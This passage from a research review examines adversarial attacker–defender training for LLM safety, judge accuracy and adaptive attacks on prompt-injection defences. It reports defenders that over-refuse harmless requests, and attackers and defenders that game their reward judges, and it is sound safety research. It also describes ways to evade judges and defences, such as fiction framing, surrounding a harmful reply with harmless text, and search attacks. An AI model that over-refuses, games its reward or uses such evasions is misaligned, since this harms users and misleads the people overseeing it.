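Co-training weakens the incentive to convert requests. Once the defender learns to refuse harmful prompts, a converted request scores −2.5 in the same example, while a faithful harmless request that is refused still scores 0.5. A fixed defender never learns to refuse converted requests, so the attacker keeps being rewarded for them. Unlike the request for Chinese, these attacks may well have drawn out real harm, but they no longer tested the request the attacker was given.

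Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a different shortcut in AdvGRPO's multi-turn training, where attackers commonly started answering the harmful request themselves. This could raise the attack score, which depends on what the defender's reply contains, because a defender that repeats or tidies up the attacker's text may appear to have produced the harmful content itself. The attackers could also have answered simply because they had just been trained not to refuse.

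Their rule against code blocks, headings and numbered lists targets this shortcut, but an attacker could avoid it by answering in plain paragraphs. The rule also cancels only the prompt score, so the attacker keeps whatever attack score the reply received. GPT-Red instead filters by content, rejecting jailbreaks that supply the harmful material and ask only for a superficial change to it.

Attackers can exploit extra rewards as well as the attack score. With a strong bonus for randomness, AdvGRPO's attacker wrote incoherent text.

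### Defenders that avoid the judge or refuse too much

Bullwinkel and colleagues penalize replies with many non-Latin letters as a precaution against defenders that switch languages to escape the judge. A defender could still switch to Vietnamese, Swahili or Indonesian without penalty, because all three use the Latin alphabet. And if a user asks in English for a translation into Japanese, a correct answer would get no reward. GPT-Red's program makes much the same mistake with Chinese, though not because of a rule meant to prevent cheating.

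The evidence of excessive refusal is much better. The table shows results for eight-billion-parameter Llama models. The first four rows come from tests by Paulus and colleagues and the last two from Liu and colleagues, so each defender should be compared with the original model from the same tests. LifelongSA is another system that trains an attacker and a defender in turns.

| Model | ASR per prompt on harmful WildJailbreak requests | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
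|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first set of tests | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| AdvGame, standard version | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| AdvGame, trained with GRPO | 1.5% | 45.6% | 80.8% |
| LifelongSA | 0.1% | 11.2% | 59.2% |
| Original, second set of tests | 67.5% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Self-RedTeam without private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 98.5% |

LifelongSA is nearly perfect when judged only by attack success rate, but it refuses almost nine in ten of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Over-refusal is harder to detect in Self-RedTeam without reasoning. It answered more of the XSTest prompts than the original model did, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have concluded that it didn't over-refuse.

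XSTest's harmless requests contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. WildJailbreak's harmless requests have the elaborate framing of a jailbreak, and these defenders seem to have learned to refuse requests because of that framing.

Paulus and colleagues attribute AdvGame's result to a weak attacker. They argue that the Llama attacker produced too few of the hard harmless prompts that a defender is likely to refuse by mistake. If so, the defender may have learned to refuse harmless prompts even though the judge scored every training exchange correctly, in which case a more accurate judge would not fix the problem.

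### Scoring replies singly or in pairs

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues ran the only controlled comparison here of two ways of judging replies. In the usual version, the judge compares two replies and picks the winner. In the other, it scores each reply separately, and the reply with the higher score wins. Both versions train the models on winners and losers in the same way. The table gives ASRs per test prompt for the Qwen2.5-7B defender, along with its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness.

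| Version | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Replies scored singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |

Scoring replies one at a time tripled the ASR on HarmBench and raised it by 22 percentage points on WildJailbreak. Freezing the attacker raised it by 0.4 points on HarmBench and 8 points on WildJailbreak. On all three tests, the method of judging had at least twice as large an effect as whether the attacker learned.

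In the training curves, by contrast, both attacker and defender appeared to earn higher rewards on held-out prompts with single scores. Paulus and colleagues call the improvement misleading because the rewards in each set of curves came from a different judge, and they suggest that single scores are easier to exploit.

That explanation is plausible, but the results would look similar if single scores were noisier. Judges may be inconsistent from one reply to the next, and if a judge marks most replies 7 or 8 out of 10, its scores don't reliably show which of two replies is better. Training on many wrongly chosen winners would make the defender both less safe and less useful, as happened here, even if neither player had found a flaw to exploit. Examples of high-scoring bad replies that became more common during training would be better evidence of exploitation.

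Paulus and colleagues do not claim that the result holds everywhere, and they suggest that better reward models might solve part of the problem. In their own experiments with the GRPO-trained version of AdvGame, judging in pairs again made the defender safer but noticeably less useful, so they used single scores for their main GRPO results.

They also replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, and the recorded rewards went up. They read this as a possible sign of reward hacking. It may be, but judges can also differ in how generously they score, so the higher rewards are weak evidence of reward hacking.

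### Are Self-RedTeam's gains real?

Liu and colleagues give three arguments that their defender became safer and didn't just learn to satisfy WildGuard, the classifier that supplied its rewards.

They first retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and scored the result with WildGuard. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, the new defender should have scored worse than the original, but it did slightly better on eight of eleven measures. On WildJailbreak, for example, its ASR per prompt was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the defender trained on WildGuard.

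This is good evidence against a large exploit that works only on WildGuard. A small one is still possible, because Qwen3Guard is newer and more capable, and better training could have hidden the loss of whatever the exploit had gained. Harmful replies that both classifiers miss would also go undetected. All eight improvements were on harmful requests, while both measures of willingness to answer harmless ones fell by about a point or less, so the new defender may have been a little more cautious as well as better at spotting attacks.

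The second argument is more convincing because the defenders also improved when both the attacks and the judges were new to them. HarmBench's classifier scored two automated attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns. Attack success rates fell in all nine comparisons for the three Qwen models. Some of the gains are small, though. X-Teaming used 50 harmful goals, so the fall from 88% to 80% on Qwen2.5-7B is a difference of only four goals.

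The third argument doesn't hold as stated. Liu and colleagues write that four benchmarks (XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench) are scored against their own predefined labels and not by a guard model. But those labels can only describe the prompts, so something still has to judge whether each new reply is harmful or a refusal. According to the paper's appendix, a "harmfulness or refusal classifier" does this in its safety tests. If that classifier is WildGuard, these benchmarks are not independent of the training judge. The claim that the method improves results on all four also has an exception, since Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe replies on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

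Paulus and colleagues ran a better test, using the weights that Liu and colleagues had released for Qwen2.5-7B and scoring the replies with GPT-4o. The table shows attack success rates per prompt before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Test | Liu and colleagues' results | Reduction | Paulus and colleagues' results | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 27.8% → 16.1% | 42% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 47% |
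| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 43% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 41% |
| WildGuardTest jailbreaks | 30.3% → 17.9% | 41% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 43% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 43% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 0% |

The two groups found almost the same proportional improvement on three of the tests, which is hard to explain if the defender had merely learned to fool WildGuard. The improvement vanished on DAN, one of the four benchmarks in the third argument. This could be because the defender exploited the judge or because the two groups prompted the model differently. When Paulus and colleagues trained a Llama defender with the Self-RedTeam code, its ASR on DAN did fall, from 49.3% to 32.3%. Most of Self-RedTeam's gains look real, but someone would need to read the replies to check the gain on DAN.

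### Remedies

Judging in pairs has the best experimental support, with large gains on three benchmarks. But the evidence comes from one system and a small model, and the GRPO version's extra safety came with reduced usefulness.

Using a better judge appears to help modestly. When Liu and colleagues replaced WildGuard with Qwen3Guard, the average relative gain across their benchmarks was 4.0%. Training the defender alongside the attacker also helps with unfaithful rewriting, for the reasons given above. It doesn't help with a check like the one that fails Chinese text, because the attacker would continue to earn reward until the defender stopped writing Chinese.

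Almost every system has rules that reject invalid attacks. These rules are sensible and add little overhead, but the evidence that they work is weak. Wallace and colleagues say that agents have many ways to cheat by editing things a realistic attacker couldn't touch. They also say their checks are highly effective, but they base this on a qualitative assessment. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of their training recipe one at a time, but did not test their rules on formatting and language. Running the same training with and without these rules, then reading a sample of the highest-scoring attacks from each run, would show how much the rules contribute.

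Mixing harmless requests into training prevents blanket refusal. In AdvGRPO, helpfulness on held-out harmless requests stayed high in every variant and run. The Llama results above show that this isn't enough if the harmless requests look nothing like attacks. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding varied harmless prompts structured like jailbreaks, though they left these out of their own training to study the attacker and defender in isolation.

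Human checking is the most direct remedy, and it doesn't require guessing in advance which flaw a model will find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with methods that included an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They verified all their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited the scoring. People can't check every exchange in a training run, but they can read a sample at intervals and correct the judge before the models have trained on its mistakes for long.

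### How common the problem is

Nobody can work out from these cases how often attackers or defenders exploit the score. Wallace and colleagues call edge-case prompts "common tricks", which could mean one in five successful attacks or one in fifty. The cases are also a skewed sample, because developers report only the exploits they notice. Missed harms are harder to notice than silly attacks or mass refusals, so they could be common even though few are reported.

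The share of recorded successes that are false will also change during training, even if the judge doesn't. Suppose a judge wrongly records a success for 1% of failed attacks and catches every real success. When half of all attacks work, only about 1% of the recorded successes are false. When the defender has improved until only 1% of attacks work, about half are false. The attacker's reward therefore becomes less trustworthy as real successes become rarer. Something similar happened when Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, against a set of prompt injections written by people. The grader recorded one success, and human inspection showed that it was a mistake.

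Developers could measure the judge's error rate by having people read two random samples at several points in training. These reviewers would look for false alarms among the attacks that earned a reward and for missed harms among the replies that the judge passed as safe. If they read 300 exchanges from one group and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate in that group was below about 1%. The sample of replies passed as safe would need to be much larger, because the defender can learn from even one missed harm in 10,000 replies if training makes that kind of reply more common.

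## Measurement studies of whether attack scores track harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues print one of the attacks that AdvGRPO's trained attacker generated against GPT-4.1 to get step-by-step instructions for breaking into a secured location. The prompt was a request for a scene from a heist thriller, with technical details. GPT-4.1's reply opens with a burglar studying the perimeter fence through night-vision goggles, and HarmBench's classifier counted it as a successful attack.

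That verdict could be a poor guide to harm in three ways. A careful human reader might disagree with it, since the reply is fiction. The reader might agree that GPT-4.1 complied but doubt that a burglar would learn anything from the scene. Even if the advice works, the score doesn't measure how much damage a break-in does or how likely anyone is to attempt one.

### How often judges disagree with people

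Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful according to the majority of three human labellers. They had a language model rewrite the replies as stories. A person who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels gave each one the same label as the original reply, so the rewriting had not changed which replies were harmful. In a separate test, they put harmless text before and after each original reply.

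| Judge | False alarms, original replies | Harms missed, original replies | Harms missed, replies rewritten as stories | Harms missed, harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each figure is based on 50 replies, so WildGuard's rise from 2% to 12% on stories is a difference of only five replies. The larger changes are harder to attribute to chance. HarmBench's classifier missed three times as many harmful replies when they were written as stories. The same classifier scored AdvGRPO's attacks, which mostly ask for thrillers and crime novels, so those attacks may have produced more harmful replies than the AdvGRPO paper reports.

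WildGuard was the most accurate judge of the original replies but the least accurate once harmless text surrounded them. Self-RedTeam used WildGuard for its rewards, so a defender that learned to put each harmful answer between two harmless ones might have been rated safe every time. Nobody has reported that Self-RedTeam's defender did this, and it would have had to produce such a reply by chance before training could reinforce it.

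#### Judging replies in pairs

AdvGame's judge compares two replies, and comparison introduces other errors. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general-purpose models as judges of which of two replies was safer, using 2,303 pairs, each labelled by three people. In one test, they paired a reply with a copy that added an apology and a claim that the chatbot couldn't respond before the full original text. The right answer was always a tie, but one judge favoured the apologetic copy by a net margin of up to 98%.

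When the two replies came from different models, adding an apology to one model's replies changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the replies had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. A developer can cancel order effects by judging each pair in both orders, but there is no such simple remedy for apologies. Apologies could be a particular problem in AdvGame, where both replies come from the same defender and may be nearly alike.

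Judge models that agreed more with people were not reliably less affected by apologies and similar features. Panels of several models agreed with people more than single judges did and were less affected by these features, but even the best panels were still affected.

#### Judging replies to attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models. The researchers used plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack, then had an automatic judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark screen the replies. People labelled only those that this judge had flagged as harmful. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the flagged replies were false alarms. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but its breakdown of the ratings also shows more replies at the harmless end.)

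The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 replies, and their accuracy was close to chance. HarmBench's classifier, for example, correctly labeled only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests. Moving the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't help. On Llama's replies, a judge called JailJudge ranked a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

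HarmBench's classifier was right 83% of the time in Eiras and colleagues' test. Much of the gap between that and the larger study's coin-flip result probably comes from the choice of replies. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the larger study, so easy cases such as plain refusals were mostly missing. The coin-flip result is therefore weak evidence of a judge's accuracy over a whole training run, but it is more relevant to the attacker's reward, which comes from flagged replies. The study can't be used to estimate how many harms the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it didn't flag.

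The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on replies that all the others got wrong. The two classifiers that Liu and colleagues used to train Self-RedTeam may also make the same mistakes as each other.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely the judge is to flag a harmless reply by mistake. Best-of-N, which resamples replies to randomly altered versions of a prompt, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful.

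That correction can be too severe when a request has several flagged replies, since only one needs to be a real success. If 22% of flagged replies were real successes and the errors were independent, ten flagged replies would include at least one real success 92% of the time. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for this reason. However, errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the gain would be smaller.

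#### Wording the judge's instructions

A developer who uses a general-purpose model as judge also has to write its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions for the same marking task and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. With each version, the judge marked the same replies from six models to HarmBench's 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version.

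Much of this spread came from superficial wording, such as whether a version called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist". Versions with the same structure and framing differed by up to 20.1 points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but several in the middle swapped places.

Copyright requests were the most sensitive to wording, with a range of 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The range for chemical and biological requests was 4.3 points, but that is large relative to their average rate of 5.5%. Without human labels, Zhang couldn't determine which wording is most accurate.

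Clearer instructions may not be enough. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that 13 judges could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when the instructions defined safety differently from what they had already learned. When scoring attacks based on harmless requests, AdvGame's judge must do something unusual and favour replies that avoid answering. In an example from Paulus and colleagues' published instructions, a good chocolate cake recipe scores 0 out of 10 because it answers the question. A judge with rigid ideas about safety might give the recipe a higher score, though nobody has tested AdvGame's judge for this.

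### What happens as real successes become rare

For a judge with constant error rates, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected ASR for single attempts as

recorded ASR = t × s + f × (1 − s)

Here s is the true ASR, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures:

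| True ASR | Recorded ASR | Share of recorded successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.0% | 96% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |

Early in training, the judge's errors hardly matter. Once the true ASR has fallen to 2%, the judge records 67 successes in every 1,000 attacks, and 49 of them are false alarms. A defender rewarded for low attack scores can then gain more by avoiding responses that trigger false alarms than by fixing its remaining failures. Halving the true ASR from 2% to 1% lowers the recorded figure by less than one percentage point, so the improvement would be hard to see.

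A developer who knows the judge's error rates can solve for the true ASR:

s = (recorded ASR − f) / (t − f)

At low success rates, the estimate of true ASR depends heavily on f. A recorded ASR of 6.7% implies a true ASR of 2% if f is 5%, but 3.1% if f is 4% and 0.8% if f is 6%. Estimating f to within one point with 95% confidence would require human labels for about 1,800 failed attacks. The developer would also have to repeat the estimate during training, because the attacker learns to trigger false alarms.

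A low recorded ASR limits the judge's false-alarm rate f, which can't exceed the ASR as long as the judge flags real successes at least as often as failures. For example, GPT-4o judged 1.2% of WildGuardTest's jailbreaks against AdvGame's Qwen defender successful, so under that condition it wrongly flagged at most about 1.2% of the failures. But it could still have missed many harmful replies. Low ASRs late in training are therefore better evidence that the judge raised few false alarms than that it missed few harmful replies.

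### Jailbreaks that produce useless answers

A judge and a careful human reader can agree that a model complied with a harmful request even when its answer is useless. The 2024 StrongREJECT benchmark was an early attempt to address these "empty jailbreaks". The StrongREJECT paper tested jailbreaks on models without safety training, and also found that jailbreaks lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But a language model still graded the harmful answers, and it may not have known whether dangerous instructions would work.

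Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics or biology questions, by instruction or fine-tuning, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals. For a model that already had safety training, they rewrote school maths problems to involve alarming subjects, such as adding up bombs. As a control, they rewrote the same problems to involve odd but harmless subjects, such as unicorns, and kept only those that the model still solved.

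They measured the *jailbreak tax*, the fraction of the original accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy after a jailbreak counts only questions where the jailbreak got past the refusal, so the tax measures answer quality separately from the attack's success rate. If a model originally solves 90% of problems and solves 45% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

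The tax differed greatly between jailbreaks that were about equally good at overcoming refusals. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, reduced accuracy only slightly. Attacks that heavily rewrite the request, such as PAIR, reduced it by up to 92% on maths problems. Some of this loss could have occurred because the rewriting damaged the question itself, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version of PAIR that instructed the attacking model to change only the surrounding context.

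The learned attackers in AdvGRPO and AdvGame also rewrite requests, so some of their recorded successes may come with a large loss of ability. Their papers report how often replies were harmful but not whether the instructions in them were correct. But the best jailbreaks preserved nearly all of the original ability, so developers can't assume that jailbroken answers are useless. According to Nikolić and colleagues, results on the AgentHarm benchmark also showed little loss of ability on agent tasks, although they covered only one jailbreak.

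Maths is an imperfect substitute for harmful tasks. One mistake can ruin a long calculation, but a dangerous fact may survive a clumsy explanation.

Human labels don't necessarily track harm either. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model tried to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. A judge could match such labels perfectly and still reward useless answers. The paper cites two earlier studies which found that many apparent jailbreak successes were invented or impractical instructions.

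#### Uplift

Even correct instructions may add nothing to what a person could find with a web search. *Uplift* is how much better people can do something harmful with the model than with only the other resources available to them. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without the model on a safe task that needs similar skills, then compare the results. A judge that sees only a prompt and a reply can't measure uplift.

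Experiments with people are too slow to score every exchange in a training run. They could help developers choose which kinds of request to train on, or test whether replies with high attack scores are the ones that help people most.

### Severity and likelihood

An ordinary ASR gives every success the same weight, however serious it is. Of HarmBench's 400 requests, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A defender that failed on every copyright request and nothing else would have an ASR of 25%, so it would look less safe than one that failed only on all the chemical and biological requests, whose ASR would be 14%. Reporting results by category would show this difference.

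Some requests in safety tests are barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of the ten prompts about political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Training on such prompts would penalise a defender for good answers and encourage over-refusal.

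Graded attack scores take some account of severity. AdvGRPO's is

A = a × (c + d) / 200

The judge marks each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the attacker's goal (a), harmful content (c) and level of detail (d). A fully relevant and detailed reply scores 1.0 if its harm mark is 10 and 0.6 if its harm mark is 2. A reply with full marks for relevance and harm but none for detail scores 0.5. A thorough answer about something barely harmful can therefore score higher than a vague answer about something very harmful.

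Multiplying each attack score by a weight for the request's severity would not affect AdvGRPO's training or AdvGame's comparisons. AdvGRPO standardises scores within each group of attempts at the same request, which cancels any weight applied to the whole group. AdvGame's comparisons depend only on which reply won. In either system, developers could instead include severe requests more often or give them more weight in the final update.

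Severity weights can also magnify judging errors. If a success on a weapons request counts a thousand times as much as one on song lyrics, a single failed weapons attack misjudged as a success outweighs 999 real successes on lyrics. Developers would need a more accurate judge for the severe categories, where errors are hardest to spot without expert knowledge.

The expected harm from one kind of request depends on how often people make it, how often the model complies, how much its answer helps them and how much damage follows. The attack success rate (ASR) estimates only how often the model complies. For rare catastrophes, the other factors are very uncertain, so a single severity-weighted score could mostly reflect the developer's guesses. Publishing the success rate for each category beside the assumed weights would let readers substitute their own weights.

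### Comparing success rates across studies

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can differ because they measure different things, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, in which Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% and GCG had 31%. GCG got one reply per request. Generation Exploitation produced 392 replies under different sampling settings and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

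Repeated sampling alone can make a simple attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B unmodified requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies highly random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone introducing a jailbreak that uses many attempts should show that it beats plain resampling.

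A comparison of two defenders can also be unfair when both are scored by the same judge, because the judge may handle one defender's style better. Suppose attacks on each defender truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If it catches 76% of real successes against the first defender and wrongly flags 16% of failures, it records an ASR of 46%. If it catches 90% of real successes against the second and wrongly flags 30% of failures, it records 60%. The first defender then appears safer by 14 percentage points, although the two are equally safe. Evaluators should therefore check the judge separately on each defender's replies.

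#### One model, three sets of results

The original Qwen2.5-7B has a HarmBench ASR of 31.6% in the AdvGame paper and 18.8% in the AdvGRPO paper. Different prompts, as well as different judges, may explain the gap. HarmBench's test contains both plain harmful requests and ready-made jailbreaks. The AdvGame paper's 31.6% covers only the jailbreaks, and the paper reports 11.9% for the plain requests. The AdvGRPO paper describes its test simply as HarmBench.

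Liu and colleagues' results for the same model help separate the two explanations. All figures are ASRs per prompt:

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 69.6% | 85.9% |
| DAN | 39.0% | 36.3% | 39.3% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% (jailbreaks) | 31.6% (jailbreaks), 11.9% (plain) | 18.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% (jailbreaks) | 38.6% (jailbreaks), 3.9% (plain) | 23.7% |

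Bullwinkel and colleagues' figures are within a point of Liu and colleagues' on WildJailbreak and DAN, where all the prompts are jailbreaks. On HarmBench and WildGuardTest, which contain both plain requests and jailbreaks, Bullwinkel and colleagues' figures are lower and fall between the AdvGame paper's results for the two kinds, as they would if the two had been pooled. This suggests but doesn't prove that the choice of prompts explains much of the gap on HarmBench.

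The judge is a more likely explanation on WildJailbreak. Both groups used evaluation software from the research institute Ai2, but Paulus and colleagues replaced its judges with GPT-4o and told it to assess harmfulness instead of refusal. A reply that neither refuses nor helps can count as a successful attack when the judge assesses refusal, but not when it assesses harmfulness.

These differences affect the AdvGRPO paper's comparison of its own defenders with figures copied from the AdvGame paper. On HarmBench, AdvGRPO's better defender and AdvGame's both have an ASR of 4.7%. If AdvGRPO's figure includes plain requests, AdvGame is probably ahead, because its ASR on plain requests is only 3.1% and including them would lower its overall figure. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame has the lower ASR, at 8.5% compared with 21.2%, but AdvGame's judge also recorded fewer successes against the original model,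 so some of the gap may come from scoring.

No single correction would make the papers comparable, because GPT-4o recorded fewer successes than Liu and colleagues' judges on WildJailbreak but more on the jailbreaks in HarmBench and WildGuardTest. A fair comparison would require giving both defenders the same prompts and scoring all the replies with the same judge, after checking that judge against human judgments of each defender's replies. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no common safety protocol applied consistently across leading models, and reported that organisations differ in their judges, numbers of attempts and assumptions about attackers.

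### Outcomes that a program can check

Attack scores are most reliable when a program can check what an agent did. After a prompt injection, for example, a program can confirm that a private file reached the attacker's server, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's reply was harmful.

Checking the agent's text is less reliable. A program that searches a reply for the digits of a secret PIN will miss a PIN spelled out in words, and it may flag a number that matches by chance. A record of data leaving the system is better evidence, but the check can still miss data that the agent has encoded.

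Even a perfect check for leaks gives little information about severity, because a lunch order and a medical record both count as one leaked file unless the developer gives them different values. The check can also miss other kinds of harm. If an agent keeps the private file secret but deletes the user's other documents, the check will still record a successful defence. And a developer can't tell from the success rate in a test how often real attackers will try the same thing, or whether they could place the malicious text where the agent would read it.

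No such program is possible for most jailbreaks, because any harm happens outside the system, when someone acts on the reply, and the training run has no record of whether anyone did.

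## Tests by attackers the defender was not trained against

Even a perfect judge can only score the attacks that someone tries. A defender can look safer than it is if a developer tests it with the attacks, the attacker or the judge from its own training. In their work on AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues found that their trained attacker, with ten tries at each goal, and GCG succeeded about equally often against the original Qwen2.5-7B, on 55.6% and 61.6% of goals. After AdvGame had trained the defender, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 11.3% of goals and GCG on 25.3%. A developer who tested only with AdvGame's attacker would have found fewer than half as many failures as GCG did.

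### Twelve published defences

The broadest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve published defences with *adaptive attacks*, meaning attacks designed or optimised against the particular defence. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient search, in the form of GCG, which they ran on one defence.
- Reinforcement learning. A language model without safety training proposed an attack, saw the result and its score, and revised the attack over five rounds. It had 32 such sessions for each case, and its weights changed as it learned. It also received the methods section of the paper that had introduced the defence.
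- Evolutionary search. One language model rewrote the most promising attacks from a growing pool and another scored the results, for up to 800 queries to the defended system.
- People. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. PIGuard, a filter meant to detect injected text, did better than most, but the search attack still succeeded in 71% of cases. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. The manual checks were necessary because one learned attacker had earned a high score just by repeating a string.

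Three of the defences came from training on existing attacks. Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, failed against the learned attacker on 100% of HarmBench's goals. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, also failed in every case. There, the attacker had to make the model print a set phrase, which is harmless but easy to check. MetaSecAlign, which protects agents against injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the stored attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. Evolutionary search raised this to 96%.

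Nasr and colleagues also ran the search on models without added defences. In this table, ASR is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded at least once.

| Model | One stored attack template | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

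MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the first two rows gives a fair idea of what its training achieved. The training stopped most of the stored attacks and made the search take two to three times as many queries. This protects somewhat against a casual attacker, but very little against one who can make 800 queries.

These results are bad for defences trained on existing attacks, but they don't show that training against a learned attacker would have produced better defences, because none of the twelve defences is a chat model co-trained with a learned attacker. Nasr and colleagues argue by analogy with image recognition, where only training that searched for new attacks at every step gave meaningful robustness.

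People did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both had attacked, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from having many people with different ideas, and a developer could get some of the same benefit by running the search several times.

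### DataSentinel and the limits of a minimax result

One of the twelve defences, *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), did search for new attacks during training. It uses a minimax method to train a detector for prompt injections. The detector is a language model separate from the assistant it protects. It is told to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and to ignore the text that follows, which is the web page or email under inspection. If the key is missing from the output, the text probably contains an instruction that distracted the detector, and the system flags it. The training makes the detector *easier* to distract, so that injected instructions are more likely to make it omit the key.

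A simulated attacker has to slip past the detector and also get the assistant to do the attacker's task. It looks for the text x that maximises

−K(x) − α × T(x)

K(x) is the detector's loss on the key, which is low when the detector is likely to print the key. T(x) is the assistant's loss on the attacker's target answer, and α, set to 1, balances the two aims. The detector is then trained to make K high on the attacker's texts and low on clean ones, and the two steps alternate.

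In the formula, x can be any text. Running a separate search for every combination of user's task and attacker's task would have been too slow, so in practice every x consisted of clean text, a separator, and then the attacker's instruction and data. The search changed only the separator, a string of tokens shared by all the combinations in a round. By default, GCG updated the separator ten times in each of three rounds, starting from random tokens. The result was a meaningless string. Liu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the separator may weaken the simulated attack.

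The paper's own adaptive tests let GCG rewrite the whole text, with sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) as the attacker's task. For six of the seven user tasks, the detector missed at most 6% of the attacks. A version trained on one fixed recipe for injections missed between 16% and 43%. This supports searching for attacks during training, although the two versions also differed in how long they trained. On the seventh task, the user also wanted sentiment analysis, and the detector missed 87% of the attacks. In that case the attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction, only data that changes the answer, so nothing in the text stops the detector from repeating the key.

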